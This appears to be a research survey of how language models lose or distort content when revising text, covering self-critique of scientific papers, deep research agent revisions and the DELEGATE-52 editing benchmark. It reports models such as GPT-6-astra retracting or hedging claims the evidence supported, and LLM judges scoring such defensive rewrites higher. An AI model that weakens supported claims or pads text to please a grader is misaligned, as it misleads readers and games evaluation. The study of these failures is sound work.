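After one round of self-criticism, GPT-6-astra had retracted a quarter of the authors' claims. In one chain, it rewrote the authors' statement that a network "has better stability properties" to say that no such claim was being made. Under the same procedure, Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications but rarely retracted claims.

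GPT-6-astra's retraction rate fell to 17.4% by the third round, but the share of claims missing from its text rose from 8% to 30% over the same rounds. Some claims that it retracted in round 1 had probably disappeared by round 3, so the lower retraction rate may not be an improvement.

The polishing chains show that rewriting alone causes few of these changes. The study had no arm with an uninformative critique, so it can't isolate the effect of the critique's content. Single rewrites without a written critique suggest that the request itself matters a good deal. When the prompt asked only for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. No other model retracted more than 1%. The seven earlier GPT versions softened 14% to 28% of the claims, and the four models from other developers softened 8% to 17%.

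Leaving reviewers out of the prompt did not help much. GPT-6-astra retracted 6.6% of the claims when asked to make a paragraph "scientifically accurate", about the same as in a rerun of the peer-review prompt (6.2%). When asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, it retracted 3.1% but still softened 31%.

The prompts in the chains also banned new results, numbers and citations, but Claude Opus 5.5 still added material in later rounds, including citations to model architectures published after the paper. Liao and colleagues did not count altered numbers, so the chains provide no estimate of how often revision changes them.

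### Supported claims

Softening an exaggerated claim improves a paper, so the totals above mix repairs with damage. To separate them, Liao and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with a sheet of the paper's methods and results. It labelled 52% of the 482 claims as supported. This is how those claims fared:

| Models and procedure | Supported claims softened | Supported claims retracted |
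|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra, one rewrite for peer review | 35% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6-astra, one rewrite to address a reviewer's likely concerns | 27% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6-astra combined, one review-and-revise round | 32% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one review-and-revise round | 18% | 0% |
| Four models from other developers combined, one rewrite for peer review | 9% | 0.3% |

By these labels, one round of self-critique led the three GPT models to weaken or withdraw 45% of the claims that the evidence supported. If this figure is even roughly right, the damage rate is high compared with those in the question-answering experiments, although a softened claim is usually less harmful than a wrong answer.

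The labels are only partly reliable. Two doctoral students checked a sample, and both agreed with 9 of the 12 "supported" labels. They agreed with none of the 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels the model had assigned. The table can therefore give a rough idea of what happened to supported claims, but the labels can't show whether the models treated exaggerated claims more harshly.

### Justified retractions and losses

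A retraction is justified if the source data do not support the claim as strongly as the authors stated it. Otherwise, it removes a supported claim. The reviser's tone does not show whether the retraction is justified, and neither does the paragraph alone, because the evidence may be in a table several pages away.

Liao and colleagues therefore had two other doctoral students read the full papers and judge 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's rewrites. The rewrites came from the prompt to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The tracking model had marked 46 of the claims as retracted. Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the 58, and these are the changes on which they agreed:

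| Both students' view of the claim | Changes | Both thought the change justified | Both thought it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted by the paper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Supported by the paper | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| An explanation that the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 | 4 |

Retracting one explanation of a result was justified because the paper had never separated input length from other characteristics of its datasets, so the explanation went further than the evidence. Another change, to a paper on simplified research summaries, was unnecessary. The paper's readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal eLife simplified more, but GPT-6-astra, which had not seen the scores, wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". A human editor with only that paragraph might have had the same doubt, but could have asked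 for the data before rewriting the conclusion.

The students labeled fewer changes as retractions than the tracking model did, and both students applied the label to only 18 changes. They agreed that 13 of these were justified and one was unnecessary, and none involved a claim that both considered supported. But according to the automatic labels, about 30% of the claims retracted under this prompt were supported. The students' judgments deserve more weight because they had the whole paper. The 13.0% figure for the review-and-revise chains is therefore probably too high, though nobody checked those chains by hand.

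The distinction is easier to apply to a report written from a table. A reviser can check in the table whether revenue rose 10.5%, so they should never soften that statement. If the draft added that revenue rose because of a new pricing policy, the reviser couldn't check that claim against the table, and could reasonably qualify the explanation while leaving the figure alone.

### Higher scores for more cautious text

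On a scale of 1 to 10, two AI reviewers scored rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns 0.7 to 1.3 points higher overall than polished versions by the same model. To find out why, Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph, and the overall score fell by 0.82 points. Part of the fall may reflect lost content, since the deletions removed about a fifth of the words.

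The students who read the full papers also judged 60 of these qualifications, and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were justified and 3 were wrong. In a separate test, too small to generalise from, four doctoral students found GPT-6-astra's defensive versions harder to read, and their rating of how certain the authors seemed fell from 4.35 to 3.38 out of 5.

A loop that keeps whichever version an LLM judge scores higher could reward this kind of change in every round. The risk is greatest if the judge, like these reviewers, must assume the numbers are correct and can assess only whether the wording is safe.

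### Rewriting without a critique

A model does some damage whenever it rewrites a text, with or without a critic. Three larger or broader studies indicate how much, although they measure different things.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, the 23 model versions kept an average of 74.8% to 90.4% of the numerals across 91,953 rewritten abstracts. The median was 100% for every version, but a third of the abstracts had no numerals and scored 100% automatically. The median therefore guarantees only that about a quarter of the abstracts with numerals kept them all. The typical abstract with numerals had two different ones, so losing one would halve its score.

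Much of this loss probably comes from the intermediate bullet points, since a number left out of them was unlikely to reappear in the rewrite. The two people who read a sample of the rewrites also found additions, including a titration procedure that was not in the original abstract.

Rewritten peer reviews were more faithful to their originals. In *PEERREVEAL* (Li, Duarte and Li, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared 1,810 rewritten reviews with the human originals and judged 91.2% faithful. The rate was 97.9% in machine learning, 88.8% in psychology and social science, and 86.7% for the journal Nature Communications. The rewrites preserved the reviewer's overall judgement in 99.5% of cases. Most unfaithful versions lost a detail, such as a citation or a correction to one line. The rewrites had passed a fidelity check before entering the collection, so the rate for unfiltered output is probably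 lower. Judging each review as a whole also gives little indication of whether its figures changed.

People were less satisfied with rewrites of single scientific claims about tables and figures. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four researchers judged 282 of these rewrites and considered 81.8% consistent with the original meaning. They often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning. Rewrites meant to impress reviewers were judged consistent least often, at 74.5%.

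In one example, when asked for a cautious tone, the model changed 46.6% to "approximately 46.6%", 9.4% to "about 9.4%" and 13% to "roughly 13%". The digits are unchanged, but the sentence now presents exact survey results as estimates. Wu and colleagues describe this as a common failure and note that it makes a claim harder to disprove.

None of these rewrites followed a critique, so they give a level to compare against but cannot show what a critique does. The published percentages also cannot replace a control arm that rewrites the same reports without a critique, because the texts, prompts and scoring rules all differ.

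### Medical, financial and data-based text

Tests that track individual numbers through a critique are hard to find for medical, financial or table-based writing, though some may exist. The nearest example is *Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (2026), which describes a system that revises model-written CT reports using measurements from outside the draft. Every diameter added in revision matched the supplied measurement after rounding, and 557 of 558 additions named the blood vessel specified by the revision rule.

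The system was less predictable with values already in the draft. It removed 127 from one model's reports and none from another's. Some of the removed values may have been wrong or unnecessary, so the count doesn't measure how much harm the removals did. Still, a system revising with good outside data can insert new figures almost perfectly and also delete existing ones.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) studies critiques that cover a whole project, including its code and a written paper. A grader scored the project again after each of 294 revisions. Where a criterion had scored below the maximum and the writer changed a relevant file, the score rose in 47% of cases and fell in 6%. These rates are encouraging, but they leave out criteria that already had full marks and could only get worse. Another 26 revisions left a previously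 working project unable to run, nearly always because the writer ran out of time or tool calls. A paper can also gain marks for its results section even though one of its figures no longer matches the code's output.

In *HLER*, average reviewer scores rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10 over the rounds of revision, and clarity improved most. As with the *MaRGen* market reports, the higher scores do not show that the figures are right.

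*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes a revision prompt for financial documents that addresses several of these problems. The model answers a question from a financial report, and a verifier returns a score and comments. The reviser then receives the report again along with the feedback. The prompt warns that the verifier may be wrong and tells the reviser to keep any answer the report still supports. If the reviser finds an error, it must also recalculate every result the error affects. In the revenue example, correcting 2025 revenue from $42.6 million to $46.2 million would also change the growth rate from 1.9% to 10.5%.

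## Content lost when research reports are revised

A reviser can lose much more content from a long report than from a single paragraph. Deep research agents write such reports by searching the web over many steps and combining what they find into a document with citations. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether five of these agents could revise a report without losing existing content. Their evaluation suite, Mr Dre (Multi-turn Revision of Deep Research Agent Evaluation), measures lost content and lost citation support.

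### Agents, questions and feedback

The agents were OpenAI Deep Research (a version built on the small model o4-mini), Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini), Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. They answered 266 questions from three sets: 101 from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 from Dr. Bench, and 65 from ResearcherBench, which covers AI research. Each question has an average of 13 to 26 criteria for a good answer, weighted by importance.

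Each agent wrote a report and then revised it in response to one of three messages:

- **Content feedback** asked for something the report lacked. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the request from one criterion, picked at random from those the report had not fully met.
- **Format feedback** asked only for a change in layout or style, such as a glossary or bold type for key terms.
- **Reflection** gave no guidance. The message was "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

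Content feedback is close to an ideal critique because it identifies a gap that scoring had already found. False alarms should thus cause little of the damage, and most of it must come from changes the agent makes to text that the feedback did not cover. Under reflection, the agent has to find the faults itself. It can search the web again as it does this, so reflection is not strictly self-critique.

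### Incorporation rate and break rate

An LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave each criterion a score s of 1 if the report met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it did not. With w for the weight of a criterion, the measures are:

- Coverage = sum of w × s ÷ sum of w
- Incorporation rate = requested criteria that now score 1 ÷ all requested criteria
- Break rate = criteria whose score fell ÷ criteria that scored above 0 before the revision

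For format feedback, the incorporation rate is simply the share of revisions that followed the request, according to the judge.

Suppose a question has ten criteria of equal weight, and the user asks the agent to add the material for criterion 8:

| Criteria | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 (requested) | 0 | 1 |
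| 9, 10 | 0 | 0 |

The incorporation rate is 1/1, or 100%. Seven criteria scored above 0 before the revision, and two of those scores fell, so the break rate is 2/7, or 29%. Coverage drops from 60% to 55%, even though the agent did what the user asked.

The break rate counts a drop from full to partial coverage the same as a complete loss. Some criteria in *ResearchRubrics* have negative weights because they describe faults such as misinformation, and a revision that introduces one of these faults also counts as a break.

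### One round of revision

The agents carried out more than 90% of requests in nine of the ten combinations of agent and feedback type. The table gives averages over the three question sets, in percent:

| Agent | Content requests met | Format requests met | Break rate, content | Break rate, format | Break rate, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6 | 98.5 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Sonar | 92.6 | 85.5 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
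| LangChain | 93.0 | 91.1 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
| Tongyi | 90.2 | 94.3 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 94.9 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

Break rates averaged 31% under content feedback and 21% under format feedback, even though format feedback gave the agent no reason to remove anything. Under reflection, they ranged from 8.5% to 20.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit more aggressively when a request is specific than when it is vague.

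One of their examples shows how a request about style can lead to lost content. A report on the software company Palantir included a passage on the company's history, and the feedback asked for more varied sentence lengths. The revision dropped a paragraph. It kept September 2020 as the date when the company went public, but called the event only an "IPO". The original had loosely used that term too, but had also specified a direct listing, which is a different procedure. Checking only the dates would not have caught this change.

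Coverage fell in most cases, though by less than the break rates might suggest. A *ResearchRubrics* question has about 26 criteria. If a report covered 17 of them, a break rate of 31% would affect about five, and making the requested change could add one. A net loss of four whole criteria would lower coverage by about 15 points, but under content feedback, measured coverage on this set fell by between 2.7 and 11.5 points. Many breaks were therefore probably partial, or the revisions met other criteria that the feedback hadn't asked for.

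LangChain's agent was the only one whose coverage clearly rose under reflection, by 3.2 to 3.8 points depending on the question set. It also had the lowest break rate, and its reports grew from an average of 62 factual claims to about 73.

When agents were asked for more additions at once, coverage rose and the break rate fell, and the agents still made most of the requested additions. Someone with five complaints about a report should probably send them together, because each separate round of revision risks losing content from anywhere in the report.

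### Citation support

Two further measures concern the factual claims in a report. A model extracts the claims and notes which web pages the report cites for each. The judge then decides whether those pages support the claim:

- Citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation
- Claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all factual claims

A report with ten claims, six of them cited and four of those supported, has a faithfulness of 4/6, or 67%, and a groundedness of 4/10, or 40%. Both scores can rise without any claim becoming better supported. Removing the citations from the two unsupported claims would raise faithfulness to 100%, and deleting the four uncited claims would raise groundedness to 67%.

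The average number of supported claims per report is a more direct measure of revision's effect. Chen and colleagues left Tongyi out because it was not trained to cite sources.

| Agent | First report | After content feedback | After format feedback | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| Sonar | 96.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 9.4 |
| LangChain | 27.3 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 29.0 |
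| DR Tulu | 43.0 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 41.4 |

Sonar's faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points after reflection, depending on the question set, mainly because 68% of its revised reports had no citations. The remaining citations were also worse, with support for only about 38% of cited claims on average, down from about 77% before the revision. An uncited claim may still be true, but readers who want to check a figure can no longer trace it to its source.

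OpenAI's agent lost almost half its supported claims under content feedback. LangChain's agent gained a few supported claims overall under reflection but added many more unsupported ones, so its groundedness fell. DR Tulu was the steadiest of the four agents.

These measures also have weaknesses. Using a small model to shorten each cited page to about a fifth of its length saved money, but the judge received only the summary. A correct citation looks unsupported if the summary leaves out the relevant figure or the page fails to load. These problems probably lower all the scores, but they would not explain why Sonar stopped citing sources.

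### Four turns

Chen and colleagues extended the test to four turns, a first report and three revisions, on 75 of the questions. Each revision followed a new content request. They compared actual coverage with an ideal case in which the agent met every request and lost none of the content it had already covered. By the fourth turn, coverage was 9 points (OpenAI) to 26 points (Sonar) below the ideal.

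Over repeated revisions, the average rate at which three agents (OpenAI's, LangChain's and DR Tulu) broke content fell from 33% to 21%, and their coverage gradually improved. Sonar and Tongyi kept breaking content at a high rate and made little or no progress.

The agents also undid their own earlier fixes, even though they could still see the earlier requests. Sonar's first revision included 90% of the requested additions, but by the fourth turn its report included only 66% of all the additions requested so far. If Sonar met about 90% of the newest requests, as agents typically did, only about 54% of the additions from the two earlier rounds remained. A user who checks each revision only for the latest correction would not notice these losses.

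### Two attempted remedies

The first remedy was a detailed edit plan. GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a list of insertions, deletions and modifications, each with a short quotation from the report to show where it applies. The agent received this plan with instructions to change nothing else. The second remedy was to have another model revise the report instead of the agent. This model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, follows instructions well and could run up to ten web searches.

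Chen and colleagues tried both on two agents. These are the results for content feedback, with changes in percentage points from the first report:

| Agent and remedy | Break rate | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Claim groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, none | 29.6% | −3.7 | −22.2 | −13.9 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1% | +2.2 | −26.3 | −13.8 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7% | +5.1 | −30.4 | −9.4 |
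| DR Tulu, none | 25.6% | +0.6 | −4.1 | −4.0 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1% | +3.4 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5% | +5.8 | −8.4 | −11.3 |

The separate reviser cut the break rate on OpenAI's reports by almost two-thirds, and coverage rose instead of falling. But citation faithfulness, which coverage does not measure, fell from 74.6% to 44.2%, lower than with no remedy. Groundedness fell less than before, which suggests that the reviser attached citations to more claims but often to pages that did not support them.

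For DR Tulu, the edit plan roughly halved the break rate and slightly improved both citation measures. This is the only combination in the table with no loss. Neither remedy helped much with format feedback, where break rates stayed between 12% and 17%.

Both remedies rely on instructions. The model still writes out the whole report again, so it can change a paragraph that the plan never mentioned.

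### How much of the break rate is judge noise

Inconsistent scoring raises the break rate but does not raise coverage on average. This is because the break rate includes only criteria the report had already met at least partly, and higher scores on some of these criteria do not offset lower scores on others.

Suppose a report meets 60 of 100 criteria, and a judge marks each one as met or unmet, with a random 5% error rate. On the first scoring, the judge marks 57 of the 60 as met, along with 2 of the other 40. When it scores the same report again, it rejects about 3 of the 57 and both of the 2. The break rate is therefore about 8% (5 of 59), even though the report hasn't been revised. Coverage stays at 59% on average because about as many criteria switch from unmet to met.

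An error rate of 5% would be good for a judge. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 models' verdicts on single criteria with human verdicts, and the best model reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports. They did not test GPT-4.1-mini. Polling the same judge several times helped only modestly on research reports, which suggests that many errors are not random. If a judge makes the same mistake on a report before and after revision, that mistake does not add to the break rate.

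Using three grades probably adds noise, because a judge that is inconsistent between "partial" and "full" can create a break. Sharma and colleagues found that judges matched human graders much better with two grades than with three. The F1 score, averaged over the grades, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that gap is inevitable because three options leave more room to disagree, but *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports the same pattern for three judges and adopts two grades. On ResearcherBench, one of the sets in Mr Dre, *Autorubric* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another on 78.5% of criteria, which suggests that a fair number of the criteria are hard to grade.

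Chen and colleagues did not score an unchanged report twice, nor did they score a paraphrase that kept its content. The paraphrase would be the better control because they ran the judge at its least random setting, where it might give identical text the same score but still change the score when only the wording changed.

The researchers checked some of the breaks by hand. They drew 30 criteria that the judge had marked as met in the first report and broken in the second, and two of the researchers said whether they agreed with each of the 60 verdicts. Agreement was 95.8%. This result is limited because it covers only cases the judge had already flagged, and the two researchers were responding to verdicts instead of grading from scratch. But it does address the main worry, that noise produced most of the breaks, because in that case they should have disagreed with many more of the verdicts.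 With 30 cases, the true share of false breaks could still be about a fifth, and none of the cases came from reflection, where the break rates are lowest and noise matters most.

One of the paper's significance tests compares the break rate with zero, but a noisy judge's errors would produce a significant result even if nothing had been revised. The tests on coverage are better evidence, since random errors should not push coverage in either direction. Coverage fell significantly for all five agents under format feedback, for all but DR Tulu under content feedback, and for only OpenAI's agent and Sonar under reflection.

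Noise as large as in the example could explain nearly all of LangChain's 8.5% loss under reflection. The same agent's 38.6% loss under content feedback is too large to explain this way unless the judge became far less reliable on those revisions. The large losses are therefore real, though the exact percentages are probably somewhat too high.

### Rewriting from scratch

A follow-up study points to a likely cause. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, ran three models in LangChain's framework on 50 tasks, using a different judge and yes-or-no criteria. The framework plans, searches and writes the report anew on every turn. After a request to reflect, the reports gained and lost these numbers of criteria, out of 1,998:

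| Model | All criteria gained | All criteria lost | Factual criteria gained | Factual criteria lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 174 | 112 | 95 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 158 | 145 | 72 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 199 | 198 | 105 | 123 |

The small gain for GPT-4.1-mini agrees with the earlier result for LangChain's agent, which ran mainly on the same model. For the other two, gains and losses almost cancelled out. An agent that ignored its first report and wrote a second one of the same quality would produce this pattern, and so would a noisy judge. A useful control would count the differences between two reports written independently by each agent.

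Sabharwal and colleagues also measured how much of the old text survived. Here the agents received guidance on where their research had fallen short, and the comparison is between their second and third reports:

| Model | Cited pages kept | Five-word sequences kept | Met criteria lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54% | 27% | 9% |

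The model that kept the most text lost the fewest criteria. Three models are too few to show that rewriting causes the losses, but it plausibly does, because an agent that starts over has to find and include every earlier fact again. The agent can lose a fact it never doubted, unlike in the peer-review experiments, where models deliberately retracted supported claims.

### What this means for figures

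Neither coverage nor citation faithfulness measures numerical accuracy. The judge that scores coverage is given the question, the report and the criterion, but no source data. If the criterion is that the report discusses revenue growth, "Revenue rose 1.9%" satisfies it as well as "Revenue rose 10.5%". Citation faithfulness comes closer, since a wrong figure should not match the cited page, but it would count the error only as one more unsupported claim, and it ignores figures without citations. Neither study reports how often revision corrupts numbers.

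In one case from Sabharwal and colleagues, GPT-4.1 wrote a financial analysis of the exchange operator CME Group, and the feedback advised it to use quarterly filings. The revision added three missing items: operating cash flow of $892.7 million for the first quarter of 2024, the size of the company's credit line and one of its debts. But it also replaced the correct net income for that quarter with a wrong figure and dropped a $500 million note due in 2028 from the list of debts. The feedback had not asked for either change. Sabharwal and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often such errors occur.

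Most of the agents in Mr Dre are 2025 systems, well behind the current ones. Chen and colleagues tested a stronger version of OpenAI's agent, built on o3, on ten questions from *ResearchRubrics*. Its break rate was 4.6% under reflection, 8.4% under format feedback and 19.1% under content feedback. These rates are lower than the o4-mini version's averages on the full sets, but ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison, and o3 is also an old model.

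## Errors that build up over many edits

The research agents in Mr Dre undid some of their own corrections within four turns. A document in ordinary use may go through many more edits, and a small loss in each could add up. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from April 2026, measures the total loss over 20 edits and scores it with ordinary code instead of an LLM judge. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used it to test 19 models.

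In the benchmark, a model receives a document and an instruction and returns the edited document, and no critic checks the result before the next edit. The scores therefore measure how well the model handles data when revising, not the effect of critique.

### Edits that the model has to undo

DELEGATE-52 contains 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and usually 5 to 10 editing tasks. It also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related files that the tasks do not require.

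Every task pairs an instruction with its inverse. One accounting environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. With M for the model, s for the original document and t for the edited one, a round trip is:

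1. Forward edit: t = M(s, forward instruction)
2. Inverse edit: ŝ = M(t, inverse instruction)
3. Score: the similarity of s and ŝ, from 0 to 1

A perfect model would return the original ledger. If a payment of $412 comes back as $421, the model made a mistake in one of the two edits. Comparing the result with the original meant that nobody had to write a correct answer for each of the 2,125 tasks. Other tasks for the same ledger include converting the amounts to euros and grouping the entries by the person reimbursed. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of a document's sections, the instructions require the model to record that information in a separate file.

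The main test chains ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each trip after the first starts from the document the last one produced, including any errors, so only the first trip uses the original.

A model that returned every document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts to follow the instruction, including 16.7% that were only partial. Partial edits are probably easier to reverse, which would make the scores slightly too high.

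DELEGATE-52 tests only reversible edits, which is a more serious limit for reports. This excludes cutting a text or rewriting it for style, which are among the most common changes critics ask for. For example, the benchmark could not include a task to simplify the revenue sentence the critic found too dense.

### Comparing content with a parser

For each field, Laban and colleagues built a parser, which turns a document into structured data, and a scoring function, which compares two parsed documents. The recipe parser extracts each ingredient's name, quantity and unit, along with the steps and tips. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%.

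Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply. Changing 200 g to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, because the parser treats the two quantities as equal. Reordering the ingredient list doesn't affect it either.

The researchers tested each scoring function by deleting parts of a document. Removing a quarter of its blocks, for example, had to lower the score to 75% or less. They also checked whether very low scores came from the parser rejecting correct output because of a formatting quirk, and fixed the parser when they did. A parser can still miss errors in content it doesn't extract.

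The result is a similarity score for the whole document, so 80% does not mean that 80% of the figures are right. A recipe with every quantity correct could lose points for a missing step.

### Scores after 20 interactions

All 19 models lost content. These are the average scores for six of them, in percent:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
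| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost an average of about 25%, while the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were almost level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test would have been a poor guide to which was safer for long work.

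Most revision loops stop after a few rounds, so the early scores are more relevant to them. GPT 5.4 scored 89.3% after four interactions. That is still a large loss for a financial report, but these tasks reorganise whole documents, and a typical revision changes much less.

Python code was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly through all 20 interactions. Models did worse on earnings statements, among other fields. Laban and colleagues regard a model as ready for delegated work in a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 11 of the 52 fields.

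Documents with more numbers fared slightly better over a single round trip with GPT 5.2, as did repetitive ones, while ordinary prose fared worse. Because this comparison is between whole documents, it doesn't show whether the numbers in a given report survive better than the words around them, but it suggests that a table is safer for a model to edit than a paragraph describing it.

The kind of damage changed as models improved. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from wrong content by counting items, such as ledger entries, in 38 of the fields. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80%, they attribute 5 points of the loss to deletion and the other 15 to corruption. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Wrong amounts in a ledger of the right length are much harder to spot than missing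 entries. The count underestimates deletion when a model drops one entry and invents another, because the total stays the same.

### Why the loss slows down

The simplest projection assumes that every round trip destroys the same share of what is left. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip, so the projection for ten is 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, but the model kept 71.5%. The projection was also too low for the other models, giving 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 80.9%, and 39% for Kimi K2.5, which kept 64.1%.

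GPT 5.4's loss per round trip fell steadily, from 5.7% of the remaining score in the first to 0.8% in the tenth. Features of the test partly explain this decline.

Most round trips did little harm, but a few badly damaged the document. Laban and colleagues call a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total losses, yet 45% of its runs had none.

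The projection can still be right when errors are sparse. Suppose every document has a 10% chance of losing 57% of its content in each round trip. The average loss per round trip is 5.7%, so after ten round trips documents retain an average of 56% of their content. But few documents would end near that average, since about 35% would be untouched and the rest would have lost more than half their content.

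The projection fails when the risk differs between documents. Suppose half of them never lose anything and the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in each round trip. The average loss in the first round trip is again 5.7%. After ten round trips, the safe half still has all its content and the fragile half has about 30%, for an average of 65%. The average loss per round trip shrinks because the fragile documents have less content left to lose.

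The critical failures fit this pattern. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure. If every run had faced that same risk in each round trip, 45% would have had at least one by the end of the fourth, but only 37% did. No environment had run out of new tasks by then, so repeated tasks can't explain the gap.

In a separate experiment with one environment from each of 50 fields, Laban and colleagues compared their usual mixture of tasks with one task repeated ten times. GPT 5.4's scores were almost equal after the first round trip, but after ten they were 66.9% with the mixture and 87.1% with the single task. A likely reason is that an edit does most of its damage the first time. If converting a ledger to another format removes the comments, a second conversion has none left to remove. The usual mixture also repeats some tasks, because the environments have only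 about seven on average and the researchers reused them to reach ten round trips. They therefore expect that ten different tasks would have produced larger losses than they reported.

The decline slowed but did not stop. In relays of 100 interactions, again with repeated tasks, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7% and GPT 4.1 to 33.3%, and the models were still making new mistakes. Because the model cannot consult the original, its repair rate r for lost content is close to zero, so the limit r/(r + d) is also near zero, however low the damage rate d is. A reviser that has the source table at every round could do much better.

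### Tools, distractors and document length

In the main test, the model writes out the whole edited document. Tools should help, because a model that can run a program or replace one passage does not have to copy everything else. Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic set of tools for reading files, writing files and running Python. In a separate test, they removed the distractors. The scores after 20 interactions were:

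| Model | Main test | With tools | Without distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

Tools made every model worse, by about 6 points on average. The models often didn't use them for precise edits. GPT 4.1 relied on code alone in only 10% of cases. It usually wrote out the files itself, so it still had to copy the content and also had a longer record of its own actions to keep track of. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 relied on code alone more often, in 45% and 39% of cases, and lost only about 3 points each. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that a short program could complete, where tools help most.

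A more restrictive tool can protect the rest of a file. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares several ways of editing configuration files. When the model rewrote the whole file, accuracy ranged from 0.024 to 0.976, depending on how capable the model was. When ordinary code inserted the new value in the right place, accuracy was 1.000 with every model. The code received a description of the change to make, so this score covers only the insertion, not the choice of value. This method is also better suited to correcting a revenue figure than to reorganising a ledger.

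Removing distractors raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two interactions, but by 6.3 points after 20. A reviser working on one report should probably not have last year's report in its prompt unless the revision requires it.

Longer documents also degraded more. The researchers tested GPT 5.4 on documents from five fields, each prepared in different lengths. Its final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by roughly 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. Laban and colleagues call this a snowball effect, which is a little strong, since the loss per 1,000 tokens grew fivefold over ten times as many interactions. With only five fields, the results are also uneven. For example, the 6,000-token documents scored higher than the 1,000-token ones after the first round trip.

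Jiang and colleagues likewise found that agents did worse on office files as tasks required them to keep track of changes over more steps.

### The parsers compared with an LLM judge

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure could replace them. They scored each of 9,851 reconstructed documents with text overlap, embedding similarity and LLM judges, then compared the rankings with those from the parsers.

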